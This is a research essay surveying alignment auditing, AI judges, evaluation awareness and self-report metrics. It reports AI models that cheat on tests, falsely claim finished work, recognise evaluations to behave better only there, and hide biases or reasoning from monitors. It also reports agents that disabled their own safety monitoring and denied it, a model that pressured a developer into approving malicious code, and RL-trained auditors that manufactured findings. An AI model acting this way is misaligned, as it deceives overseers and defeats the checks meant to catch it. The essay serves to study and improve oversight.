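When a tool helped, it usually did so by suggesting a question the investigator would not have thought to ask. One group of models criticises AI regulation, but only when the discussion turns to specific laws. Using ordinary chat with one of these models, the investigator found the flaw in 1 investigation out of 16. When the investigator also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, it saw features about AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the flaw in 8 investigations out of 16. With the helper model and either of two tools that need no access to the target's internals, it found the flaw in 15.

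All these failures look like errors of judgment that a better investigator might avoid. Anthropic expects the gap to narrow as agents improve. But the main experiments used only Haiku, so they can't show how much a larger model would gain.

Success rates also varied widely between targets. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training in secrecy. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. On that group, nine of the twelve extra tools gave worse results than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a dangerous future model. The harder one seems the safer guess, since a model that develops a flaw by accident won't have been trained on 40,000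 documents describing it. Both groups may still be too easy, because training a model on one narrow flaw tends to leave traces that a more diffuse flaw would not.

AuditBench scores are also generous because every target has a flaw and the investigator gets ten guesses, so it can make nine false accusations without lowering its score. In a real audit, the investigator has to be able to conclude that there is nothing to find.

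### Training a small model to investigate

False accusations were the main difficulty when Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train an auditor in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Haiku 4.5 investigate other models repeatedly, with a reward after each investigation.

At first they had Haiku investigate ordinary released models and rewarded it according to how concerning the target's behaviour looked on a score derived from Petri. They also tried a simpler, all-or-nothing reward, with targets that had a hidden behaviour written into their standing instructions. In both attempts, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the Petri score ended up pressuring targets for confessions or failing outright, and the other became aggressive and manipulative.

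If a released model mostly behaves well, an auditor rewarded more for alarming transcripts can do best by making the model look bad. And if every target hides something, no accusation is wrong in principle, so the auditor has little reason to be careful before making one.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This setup was harder to exploit. They also found that they had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms down. In the best version, these made up half of the training.

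After three passes through the training material, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model without this training. Haiku's score for not raising false alarms stayed at 99.6. The two models scored about the same on a composite of the measures. Haiku's skill also carried over to AuditBench models, whose flaws come from training rather than an instruction, and to a different kind of software from the one it had trained with.

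The auditor's methods changed too. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by the strategy it used and found that the best version had stopped pushing for a confession and settled on controlled experiments. It varied the framing or the scenario and inferred from the pattern of replies how the target was reasoning. Anthropic's researchers did much the same by hand in the whistleblowing study.

A small model can investigate about as well as a large one, at least on these targets, if it is trained to. This weakens the claim that only a large model can do the job. It doesn't support the idea that a judge can simply read what it is given, since all of Haiku's improvement came from getting better at asking questions. It also suggests that the failures on AuditBench had as much to do with lack of practice as with lack of ability.

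However, Haiku had practised for this kind of test and Opus had not, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trained Opus would far outperform a trained Haiku. A developer that can afford to train the larger model may have good reason to do so. The AuditBench targets are also much weaker than the systems companies now need to audit. If the target does something the auditor can't follow, such as hiding a flaw in difficult code, practice at designing experiments may not be enough. Anthropic still chose Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, to audit Mythos 5.1.

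Both auditors scored low on realism. Training raised Haiku's score from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6, which scored 13.1.

### Whether the audits look real

One objection is that the auditor invents the whole situation, and a target that can tell may show only its best behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for every kind of test, but a simulated office full of invented files seems especially vulnerable to it.

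In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how artificial Petri's audits look. They showed a model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it could only guess. On coding tasks designed to tempt the target into cheating, standard Petri audits had a realism win rate of 4.6%.

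Much of the problem came from the auditor inventing everything. When Kissane and colleagues gave it real standing instructions, tool descriptions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%. But the target, Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. Either it had not been adjusting its behaviour much, or the audits were still not realistic enough to make a difference.

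Real materials helped little when the scenario was strange. In one audit, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Real materials alone left the win rate near zero, a more plausible storyline alone raised it to 15.0%, and using both raised it to 19.3%. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because real conversations can also look like tests. Sonnet 4.5 was more suspicious of real conversations with harmful requests than of real coding sessions.

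Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried a different remedy, a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones. Together with rewritten seed scenarios, this cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. But the new scenarios also hid the opportunities to misbehave in mundane material. Some targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they never noticed the opportunity, so a lower score in a more realistic audit doesn't always mean a better-behaved model.

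Ahlqvist and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far. Before each of the auditor's moves, a copy of the target criticises the draft and explains what makes it look like a test. The auditor rewrites the move, and another copy of the target picks the more convincing version. In the setting they used most, four drafts each go through two rounds of this process and then compete in a knockout tournament. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

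For coding tasks, they also used an add-on called DISH, which runs the target inside the real software that programmers use with it. Combining the two methods gave the best result on every model they tried. But when they started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the task itself wouldn't reveal the audit, neither method alone reached 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

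These percentages probably exaggerate the problem, since a target in the middle of an audit has no real transcript to compare it with. The differences between models are more worrying. In one set of standard audits, all run by Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 mistook the audit for the real conversation 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12%, and Opus 4.7 only 3%. This supports the view that capable targets are harder to audit. It also suggests that an equally capable auditor is not enough, because Opus 4.7 rarely made this mistake even when it was also the auditor.

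The standard audits, which were less realistic, had made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 look safer than they were and GPT-5.5 look more dangerous. In the standard audits, the auditor tended to make harmful requests openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't, partly because the realistic audits ran longer and gave it more chances to do so. Much of GPT-5.5's bad score in the standard audits had come from drastic actions such as emailing a regulator, which it took when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination.

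For roughly the cost of a realistic audit, Ahlqvist and colleagues could instead let an ordinary auditor run for 235 turns rather than 30, trying several lines of attack. The worst behaviour this drew out was more concerning than what the realistic audits found. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend the longer audit for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which they think rarely behave better because they suspect a test, and the realistic audit for models that might. Copies of the target help to design the realistic audit, so a target could try to make its own audit easier to spot. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it.

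## The case against treating any model's verdict as proof

A developer could get a clean report from the best auditor available and still have no good reason to believe it. Some researchers think better judges will not fix this, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

### Who judges the judge?

Chang and colleagues' objection that a second judge only moves the problem of trust also applies to a third judge and a fourth. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls this an infinite monitoring chain and thinks it is inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust.

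Plans to automate alignment research contain a similar chain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. A mistake about an early generation would weaken every later verdict.

The regress is real, but a chain of judges can end at anything whose answer people already know or can check for themselves. People check a thermometer this way, by putting it in ice water, whose temperature they know. The checking can also get simpler along the chain. Writing a good answer is open-ended, but a judge that compares two answers only has to choose the first, the second or a tie, and its choices are easy to count and compare. So the regress is fatal only if alignment has no cases where people can know or check the answer.

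### Labels for a state of mind

Some of a model's verdicts may be impossible to check against direct evidence. A log can show whether an agent deleted a file, but whether the agent knowingly broke its instructions depends on what it believed and wanted, which no log records directly.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, looked for examples of deception that they could label with confidence and concluded that researchers don't yet have the ones they need. They focused on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A poker player's bluff fits this definition because the player is acting on what the opponent will think. Plenty of misleading behaviour doesn't fit it. A stick insect fools predators without intending anything, and a dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go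 out, only because whining has led to playing in the garden before.

To tell whether a model is deceiving deliberately or out of habit, researchers have to change what its audience seems to believe and see whether its behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned this or just picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, but say someone would have to investigate to find out.

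Models also play roles. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, though the model may have been writing a character who lies rather than lying itself. Instructions may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this identity so firmly that they thought its belief about itself had changed.

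If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive someone, the deception is easy to label, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But this method counts every unstated deception as honest, so a judge could match the labels perfectly and still miss all of those deceptions. Suppose an agent leaves a security hole in some code and writes in its reasoning that the hole may help it escape later. Without that sentence, the same code looks like an ordinary mistake. Anyone who searches for bad transcripts that get past a judge of intent will tend to end up with cases where the intent is unstated and people can't say what the right verdict was.

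In an October 2026 case at OpenAI, agents weakened an internal safety monitor while carrying out tasks, and one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company knew what the agents had done, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation of why they did it.

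Human labels don't settle such questions either. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, pairs of people rated the same 53 transcripts. They agreed with each other 68% of the time on which kinds of influence were present, and 76% of the time on whether a model's findings were correct. On both questions, they agreed with the model more often than with each other. Kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27 for the first question and 0.14 for the second. On the second, people who ignored the transcripts but said yes and no as often as these raters did would still have agreed about 72% of the time.

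People can agree much more closely when they judge conduct. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled 2,264 actions by computer-operating agents as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, with a kappa of 0.84. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different raters and material, and influence isn't purely a matter of intent. But it fits the idea that people can agree on whether an action served the task even when they disagree about what the agent intended.

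The missing ground truth is therefore a strong objection to verdicts about motive but a weak one to verdicts about conduct. Developers want both, because knowing a model's motives helps predict what it will do in other situations. Smith and colleagues define a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does lets people predict its behaviour. By that definition, a claim about intent is a claim about behaviour across many situations, so a single transcript will rarely establish it.

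### Deciding what counts as a violation

If conduct is easier to judge, it seems natural for people to write the standard and for models to check behaviour against it. People can delegate the checking because they can sample the results and compare them with the standard. They can't delegate the choice of standard on the same grounds, because there is no further standard to compare it with.

In Anthropic's whistleblowing scenario, some models tried to report wrongdoing. A judge can reliably identify whether a model emailed a regulator. If the developer also asks whether the model should have sent the email, there is no established correct answer to check the judge's verdict against.

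The two jobs are also hard to separate. An instruction to stay within the task leaves open whether an agent fixing a bug may delete an obsolete test that gets in its way. The judge has to decide, and in doing so it sets part of the standard, perhaps in thousands of transcripts that nobody reads. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about automated testing, which looks routine but requires choosing which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and how to interpret the result. They expect agents to eventually design the measures of alignment too, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

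People have no independent standard either, and they often disagree about what a model should do. But alignment means acting as developers and users intend, so they, unlike a judge model, have the authority to correct the standard. I think this is a good reason for people to write the standard and review borderline cases, but a weak reason to stop models from doing the checking.

### How a safety case can mislead when no model is scheming

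All of this concerns single verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried about what happens when AI agents assemble many results into a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use. They set aside the possibility that the agents are scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and argue that the safety case could still be badly wrong:

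1. The purpose of the work is to estimate how likely it is that the next model is scheming. The estimate has to be well calibrated, and low enough to justify release.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and waiting. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and planted flaws, and judge how much each one reveals.
3. They then have to combine the results, which are not independent. The studies share assumptions and methods, and the agents that ran them share training data and often weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
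4. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make mistakes, especially the kind that human reviewers miss.
5. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes. In this one, the company may already have released a misaligned model by then.

Their example for the third step is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start even, and that a harmless model would pass each paper's test every time and a schemer half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false, and a schemer would then pass every test, the probability is about 9%. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely change it, even if each paper's reasoning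 were valid given that assumption. A meta-evaluator that combines summary signals has the same problem.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. There would be far more research to review, and some of it might rest on arguments that people can't follow. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

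This argument is about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues don't present a real safety case that failed this way, but they do cite evidence that models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Testers caught those errors, though, and the argument is about errors that nobody catches, which are hard to count.

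*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers a partial reply. Its automated researchers trained models to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, with success measured by benchmarks chosen in advance. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model's alignment scores came close to those of the released version. So agents can do useful alignment work when the target is fixed. But someone still has to judge how well good scores on ten benchmarks reflect alignment as a whole, and the paper warns that its finding doesn't directly apply to that judgment.

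Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for the harder judgements. Developers could train the agents on related tasks that people can check, but would need a way to tell whether the skill had carried over. Or developers could break a hard judgement into smaller ones, but some of those would still be matters of opinion, and existing methods, such as having two models debate, don't have a good way to recombine estimates that depend on one another.

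### Flaws with known answers

Planted flaws, like those in AuditBench, are the closest thing alignment has to a known standard for checking a judge's accuracy, but researchers can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of.

Researchers may also know less about a planted flaw than they think. If they train a model to give false answers after a certain trigger, they know what it will do, but it may be responding by reflex, with no intent to deceive. Training on invented documents is meant to give a model a particular belief, but Smith and colleagues point out that this sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. If researchers then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer find out whether it has the belief by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect the model's behavior beyond what it says about them. In one experiment, a model learned to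 assume that the user was a particular gender and to hide this assumption, but it still affected the model's replies.

Planted flaws are therefore more useful for identifying a bad judge than for confirming a good one. Missing an obvious planted flaw is enough to fail a judge, but a judge that finds them all may still miss a flaw of a different kind.

### What two judges can prove about each other

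Judges can also expose one another's mistakes when nobody has the answers. Suppose judges A and B each mark the same ten transcripts as violations or clean. Wherever they disagree, one of them must be wrong. Let $d$ be the number of transcripts on which they disagree and $c$ the number on which both are wrong. Their errors then add up to

$$e_A + e_B = d + 2c$$

Finding $c$ requires an answer key, unlike counting $d$. If the judges disagree on three transcripts, they have made at least three errors between them, so one has made at least two. If the developer required both to be 90% accurate, at least one must have failed, but the disagreements don't show which.

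Now suppose they agree on all ten. Then $d$ is zero and the errors add up to $2c$, where $c$ could be anything from zero to ten. Both judges could be right every time or wrong every time, and the developer would see the same thing. Agreement is weak evidence in practice too if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as related models may.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, develops this into an alarm that can work from the judges' totals alone. Suppose A reports four violations in ten transcripts and B reports seven, and the developer requires both judges to reach a minimum accuracy on violations and, separately, on clean transcripts. The method tries every possible number of true violations. If there are six, A has found at most four of them, or 67%. If there are five, B has flagged at least two of the five clean transcripts,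 so it is right on at most 60% of those. Six gives the best result of any number, so a requirement above 67% sets off the alarm whatever the right answers are.

Corrada-Emmanuel applied this to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by the people who compiled the dataset. The totals alone proved that at least one of the two graders was less than 50% accurate on some type of verdict.

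The alarm gives no false positives as long as a right answer exists. When it goes off, it shows only that no answer key would make all the judges as accurate as the developer requires. Questions about intent may have no answer key. The same logic can test human labels by treating them as one more judge. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) recommends this kind of check when people suspect that an answer key is wrong.

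### Testing a judge without an answer key

A more ambitious approach is to try to establish that a single judge is competent. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) borrows from cryptography, where one party can prove that it knows a secret without revealing it.

The judge receives an item and a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. It must produce a similar item and a label for it. A verifier then picks one of two challenges at random, checking either that the parts of the two items match on the criteria or that the items get the same overall result on the rubric. A judge that is bluffing can prepare for one challenge but not both. By de Wynter's proof, its chance of escaping detection is $(1/4)^r$ after $r$ rounds, or about 1.6% after three. The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

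- There are only two possible labels.
- The rubric, together with a rule for combining its criteria, fully determines the right label.
- The judge bluffs on an item if and only if it labels that item wrongly.
- The verifier can check the criteria.

De Wynter tested the method on chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, using GPT-4.1 as both judge and verifier. The judge passed for about 87% of items when given the rubric that human annotators had used, but for only about 1% when given a rubric for a different task. The method separated the two rubrics clearly without needing any labels.

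But passing doesn't guarantee accuracy. In another experiment, on strings of ones and zeros, a simple classifier passed every challenge but labelled only 62% of the items correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The assumption about the rubric is also the hardest to meet when judging alignment. It is reasonable for a question like "did the agent send an email without approval?", but nobody has a list of observable criteria that fully determines whether an agent meant to deceive. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure", so a bad rubric can produce misplaced confidence.

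### One instrument among several

On a milder version of this view, model judges have all these limits but should still be used. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the consistency alarm to a smoke alarm, which can't identify what is burning or put it out but is still worth having. A model judge can be useful in the same way, as one fallible tool among several.

A judge model's warnings are easier to check than its reassurances. If a judge reports that an agent disabled a log, it can cite the command, and a person can look it up without trusting the judge. A clean verdict offers nothing comparable to look up, so confidence in it should rest only on the judge's record of catching similar misbehaviour. For new kinds of misbehaviour, there may be no record.

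Using several instruments helps most when they would fail for different reasons. A second judge that reads the same chain of thought adds little protection against a model that has learned not to write its plans there. A search of the command logs adds more, since the model still has to act to carry out its plans.

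## What the generalisation gap and self-audit accuracy can show

A meta-evaluator reads the results of other tests instead of transcripts, so its verdict can be no better than those results. Two results look especially useful for catching a system that hides its flaws. The generalisation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in familiar tests and how it behaves elsewhere. Self-audit accuracy measures how well the system's reports about its own conduct match what it did. But a system that recognises tests can shrink its gap without behaving any better in real use, and a system can score well on self-audit accuracy while continuing to behave badly, as long as it reports that behaviour honestly.

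### How to calculate them

Let $m$ be the share of situations in which the candidate misbehaves. The generalisation gap is

$$G = m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{familiar}}$$

where "new" covers both unfamiliar tests and situations that resemble real use. A candidate that misbehaves in 1% of familiar tests and 4% of new ones has a gap of 3 percentage points. The reason to care about this number is that developers train models, and choose between versions of them, partly on test results. Good conduct in those tests may show only that the model has learned what to do in those tests.

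A gap can also come from lack of skill. An agent that has never used a particular program may delete the wrong files because it misread a command, and a simple count of violations wouldn't distinguish this from deliberate sabotage. Evaluators can check for this by giving the agent harmless tasks of similar difficulty in both settings. If its success rate on those tasks falls just as sharply in the unfamiliar setting, lack of skill is a plausible explanation. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a system behaves well, since one that misbehaves in 30% of both familiar and unfamiliar situations has a gap of zero.

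Self-audit accuracy is the share of the candidate's reports that match the record. This simple version breaks down when misbehaviour is rare. A candidate that breaks the rules in 1% of tasks and denies it every time is still 99% accurate, because its other denials are true. It is more useful to count the two kinds of error separately. Let $U$ be the share of its violations that the candidate fails to report, and $F$ the share of its clean tasks in which it confesses to something it didn't do. Then

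$$A = 1 - mU - (1 - m)F$$

where $A$ is the accuracy and $m$ is now the rate of violations in the tasks under review. In the example, $A$ is 99% and $U$ is 100%.

A high $U$ is worrying because a system that conceals what it does is hard to correct, and because deliberate concealment suggests that the system knew it was breaking a rule. But some unreported violations are honest mistakes. A system with a low $U$ can also behave terribly, for example by deleting a customer's database and promptly reporting it.

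$U$ also covers only the violations that somebody has found. A violation that escapes both the log search and the candidate's own report isn't counted, so the most skilful concealment doesn't raise $U$ at all. The number of known violations is often small, which makes $U$ imprecise. If a candidate commits 20 known violations in 2,000 tasks and leaves 8 of them out of its report, $U$ is 40%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

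### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct way to measure the gap is to compare tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI did this for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They looked at long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They then found decisions in real use that depended on a comparable distinction, and compared how often the models chose well in each setting.

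All six models did worse in the tests, so the gap was negative by the formula above, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about. Hsu and Arnesen think this may be due to what the models believed the tests were for. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance. Describing what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also most often wrote down a mistaken idea of the objective. For example, an agent might mistake a warning for another obstacle that the testers want it to overcome.

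This makes the gap harder to interpret than its formula suggests. The error can go either way, depending on what the model guesses, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that tests make a model look better than it is and adding a few points. The result also depends on how well Hsu and Arnesen matched the situations. If the decisions in the tests were harder than those in real use, some of the difference would have nothing to do with the models' guesses.

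Comparing tests with real use is difficult before a release decision because the candidate model has not been in real use yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with conversations from a recent deployment. Information that identifies the users is removed, the opening of each conversation is kept fixed, and the candidate continues from there. Because real users wrote the messages, there should be fewer clues that this is a test, and the mix of situations matches what people ask for. However, conversations with the previous model can't include uses that only the new model makes possible, and those may be where new misbehaviour turns up.

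Few people outside the company can repeat such a measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators, so often only the company that built a model has the most informative evidence about it. To calculate a gap, outsiders generally have to compare one kind of test with another.

### When the system recognises the test

Suppose the candidate recognises some of the new tests as tests and behaves in those exactly as it does in familiar ones. If it recognises a share $r$ of them, then

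$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1 - r)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

With a true gap of 7 points, a candidate that recognises six new tests out of seven will show a gap of 1. If it recognises them all, the gap disappears, and the candidate looks the same as one that behaves well everywhere. This is why evaluation awareness is the main threat to this signal. (The formula is a simplification, since Hsu and Arnesen's results show that awareness can make conduct in tests worse as well as better.)

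The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently published evidence of how common this awareness has become. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

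The 96% figure is easy to over-interpret. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. There is also no matching figure for real use. AISI's evidence comes from pre-deployment testing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the suspicion was correct every time. If Mythos 5.2 wonders whether it is in a test just as often when working for a real customer, the suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart, and it can't use it to behave well only in tests.

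Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model is more relevant, because it counts only the audit transcripts in which treating the situation as a test seemed to shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. Developers should want a model to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. It allows the model to mention that it suspects a test, but encourages it to act as if the consequences may be real.

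Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The evidence included a case in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

Evaluators may not be able to rely on remarks like this for much longer. AISI's researchers also gave models maths problems without letting them write out their working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest that earlier models could solve would take about 6 minutes. Recognising a test is probably much easier than solving these problems, so a model could easily do it without writing anything down. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning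 once they know they are being monitored.

### Measuring the effect of awareness

Researchers can test how awareness of being evaluated affects a model by suppressing that awareness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers looked for features of its internal activity that had become more prominent during alignment training, and turned some of them down. Several concerned fake, suspicious or fictional content. According to a FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, after researchers turned down the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model voiced its suspicions much less and misbehaved more, which moved it back towards its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI cites work on Sonnet 4.5 and on its own o3 as evidence that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

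Sonnet 4.5 may have been behaving well partly because it knew it was in a test. A feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice real fraud or danger, so turning it down could make the model careless as well as less likely to suspect a test. This experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

A simpler approach is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

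This result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling agents about an evaluation made no significant difference, even though it seems to contradict it, because peralice's line mentions what the benchmark measures. Telling an agent that its behaviour is under examination gives it information about the objective, which is the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's experiment.

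The rest of peralice's tests show how this can distort a generalisation gap. On a collection of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and close to never in most environments. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose exploitable flaws were unintentional. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved dramatically only on traps that it can distinguish from ordinary work. A developer who used fresh honeypots as the "new" situations would have measured a very small gap.

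In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better when researchers examined them, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated caused the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either explanation would predict good conduct in the tests.

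The same incident shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can be dangerous as well as misleading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It had done the same in the original incident, when the people were real. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that attacks people whenever it can persuade itself that they aren't real is not safe to release.

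All of these methods depend at some point on knowing how the model behaves when it isn't being tested. The Alignment Forum post *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this applies even to indirect measures, such as a probe for awareness or a count of how often the model mentions tests, because validating them also requires data from deployment. Developers can collect such data for existing models in ordinary use, but they can't safely collect it for situations where a model has a real opportunity to do serious harm.

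### Training models to report on themselves

Self-audit avoids part of this problem because the model reports on what it has already done, which people can often check. But models don't report reliably by default, so researchers have tried to train them to do it better.

In late 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after each answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and admitting any it had not. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure could not reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

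That number is $mU$ in the notation above, so we can't estimate $U$ from it without knowing the rate of misbehaviour, $m$. A figure of 4.4% means that the model left out about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of the cases, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. Also, a model can only confess to violations it recognises, so if it misunderstood an instruction, it may sincerely report that it complied.

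In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of describing habits they had picked up in training.

1. Start with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and train hundreds of copies, each with a different known behaviour. One copy, for instance, introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling.
2. Train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to any of the copies. When a researcher asks a copy whether it does anything unusual, the adapter should make it describe its own behaviour.
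3. Attach the adapter to copies it hasn't trained on, have another model score the descriptions for accuracy, and train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
4. Attach it to a new model that started from the same Llama model and ask the same kind of question.

The researchers tried this on several groups of models that differed from those in the training set, some of which had also been trained to hide their behaviour.

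| Models under test | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The 56 AuditBench models, each with one hidden flaw | An investigator found the flaw 59% of the time | 53% with the next best tool |
| A model with 52 habits that exploit biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) | It admitted 16 of them | 2 without the adapter |
| Nine models that obey harmful requests written in code | The correct behaviour was among five guesses 57.8% of the time | None given |
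| Two models that hide their abilities, which ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably | 33.0% of answers described something like this | 15.8% for models that don't hide them |

These are good results for a difficult problem, and the method seems to work better on larger models. In a separate series of Qwen models, accuracy on behaviours the adapter had not been trained on rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

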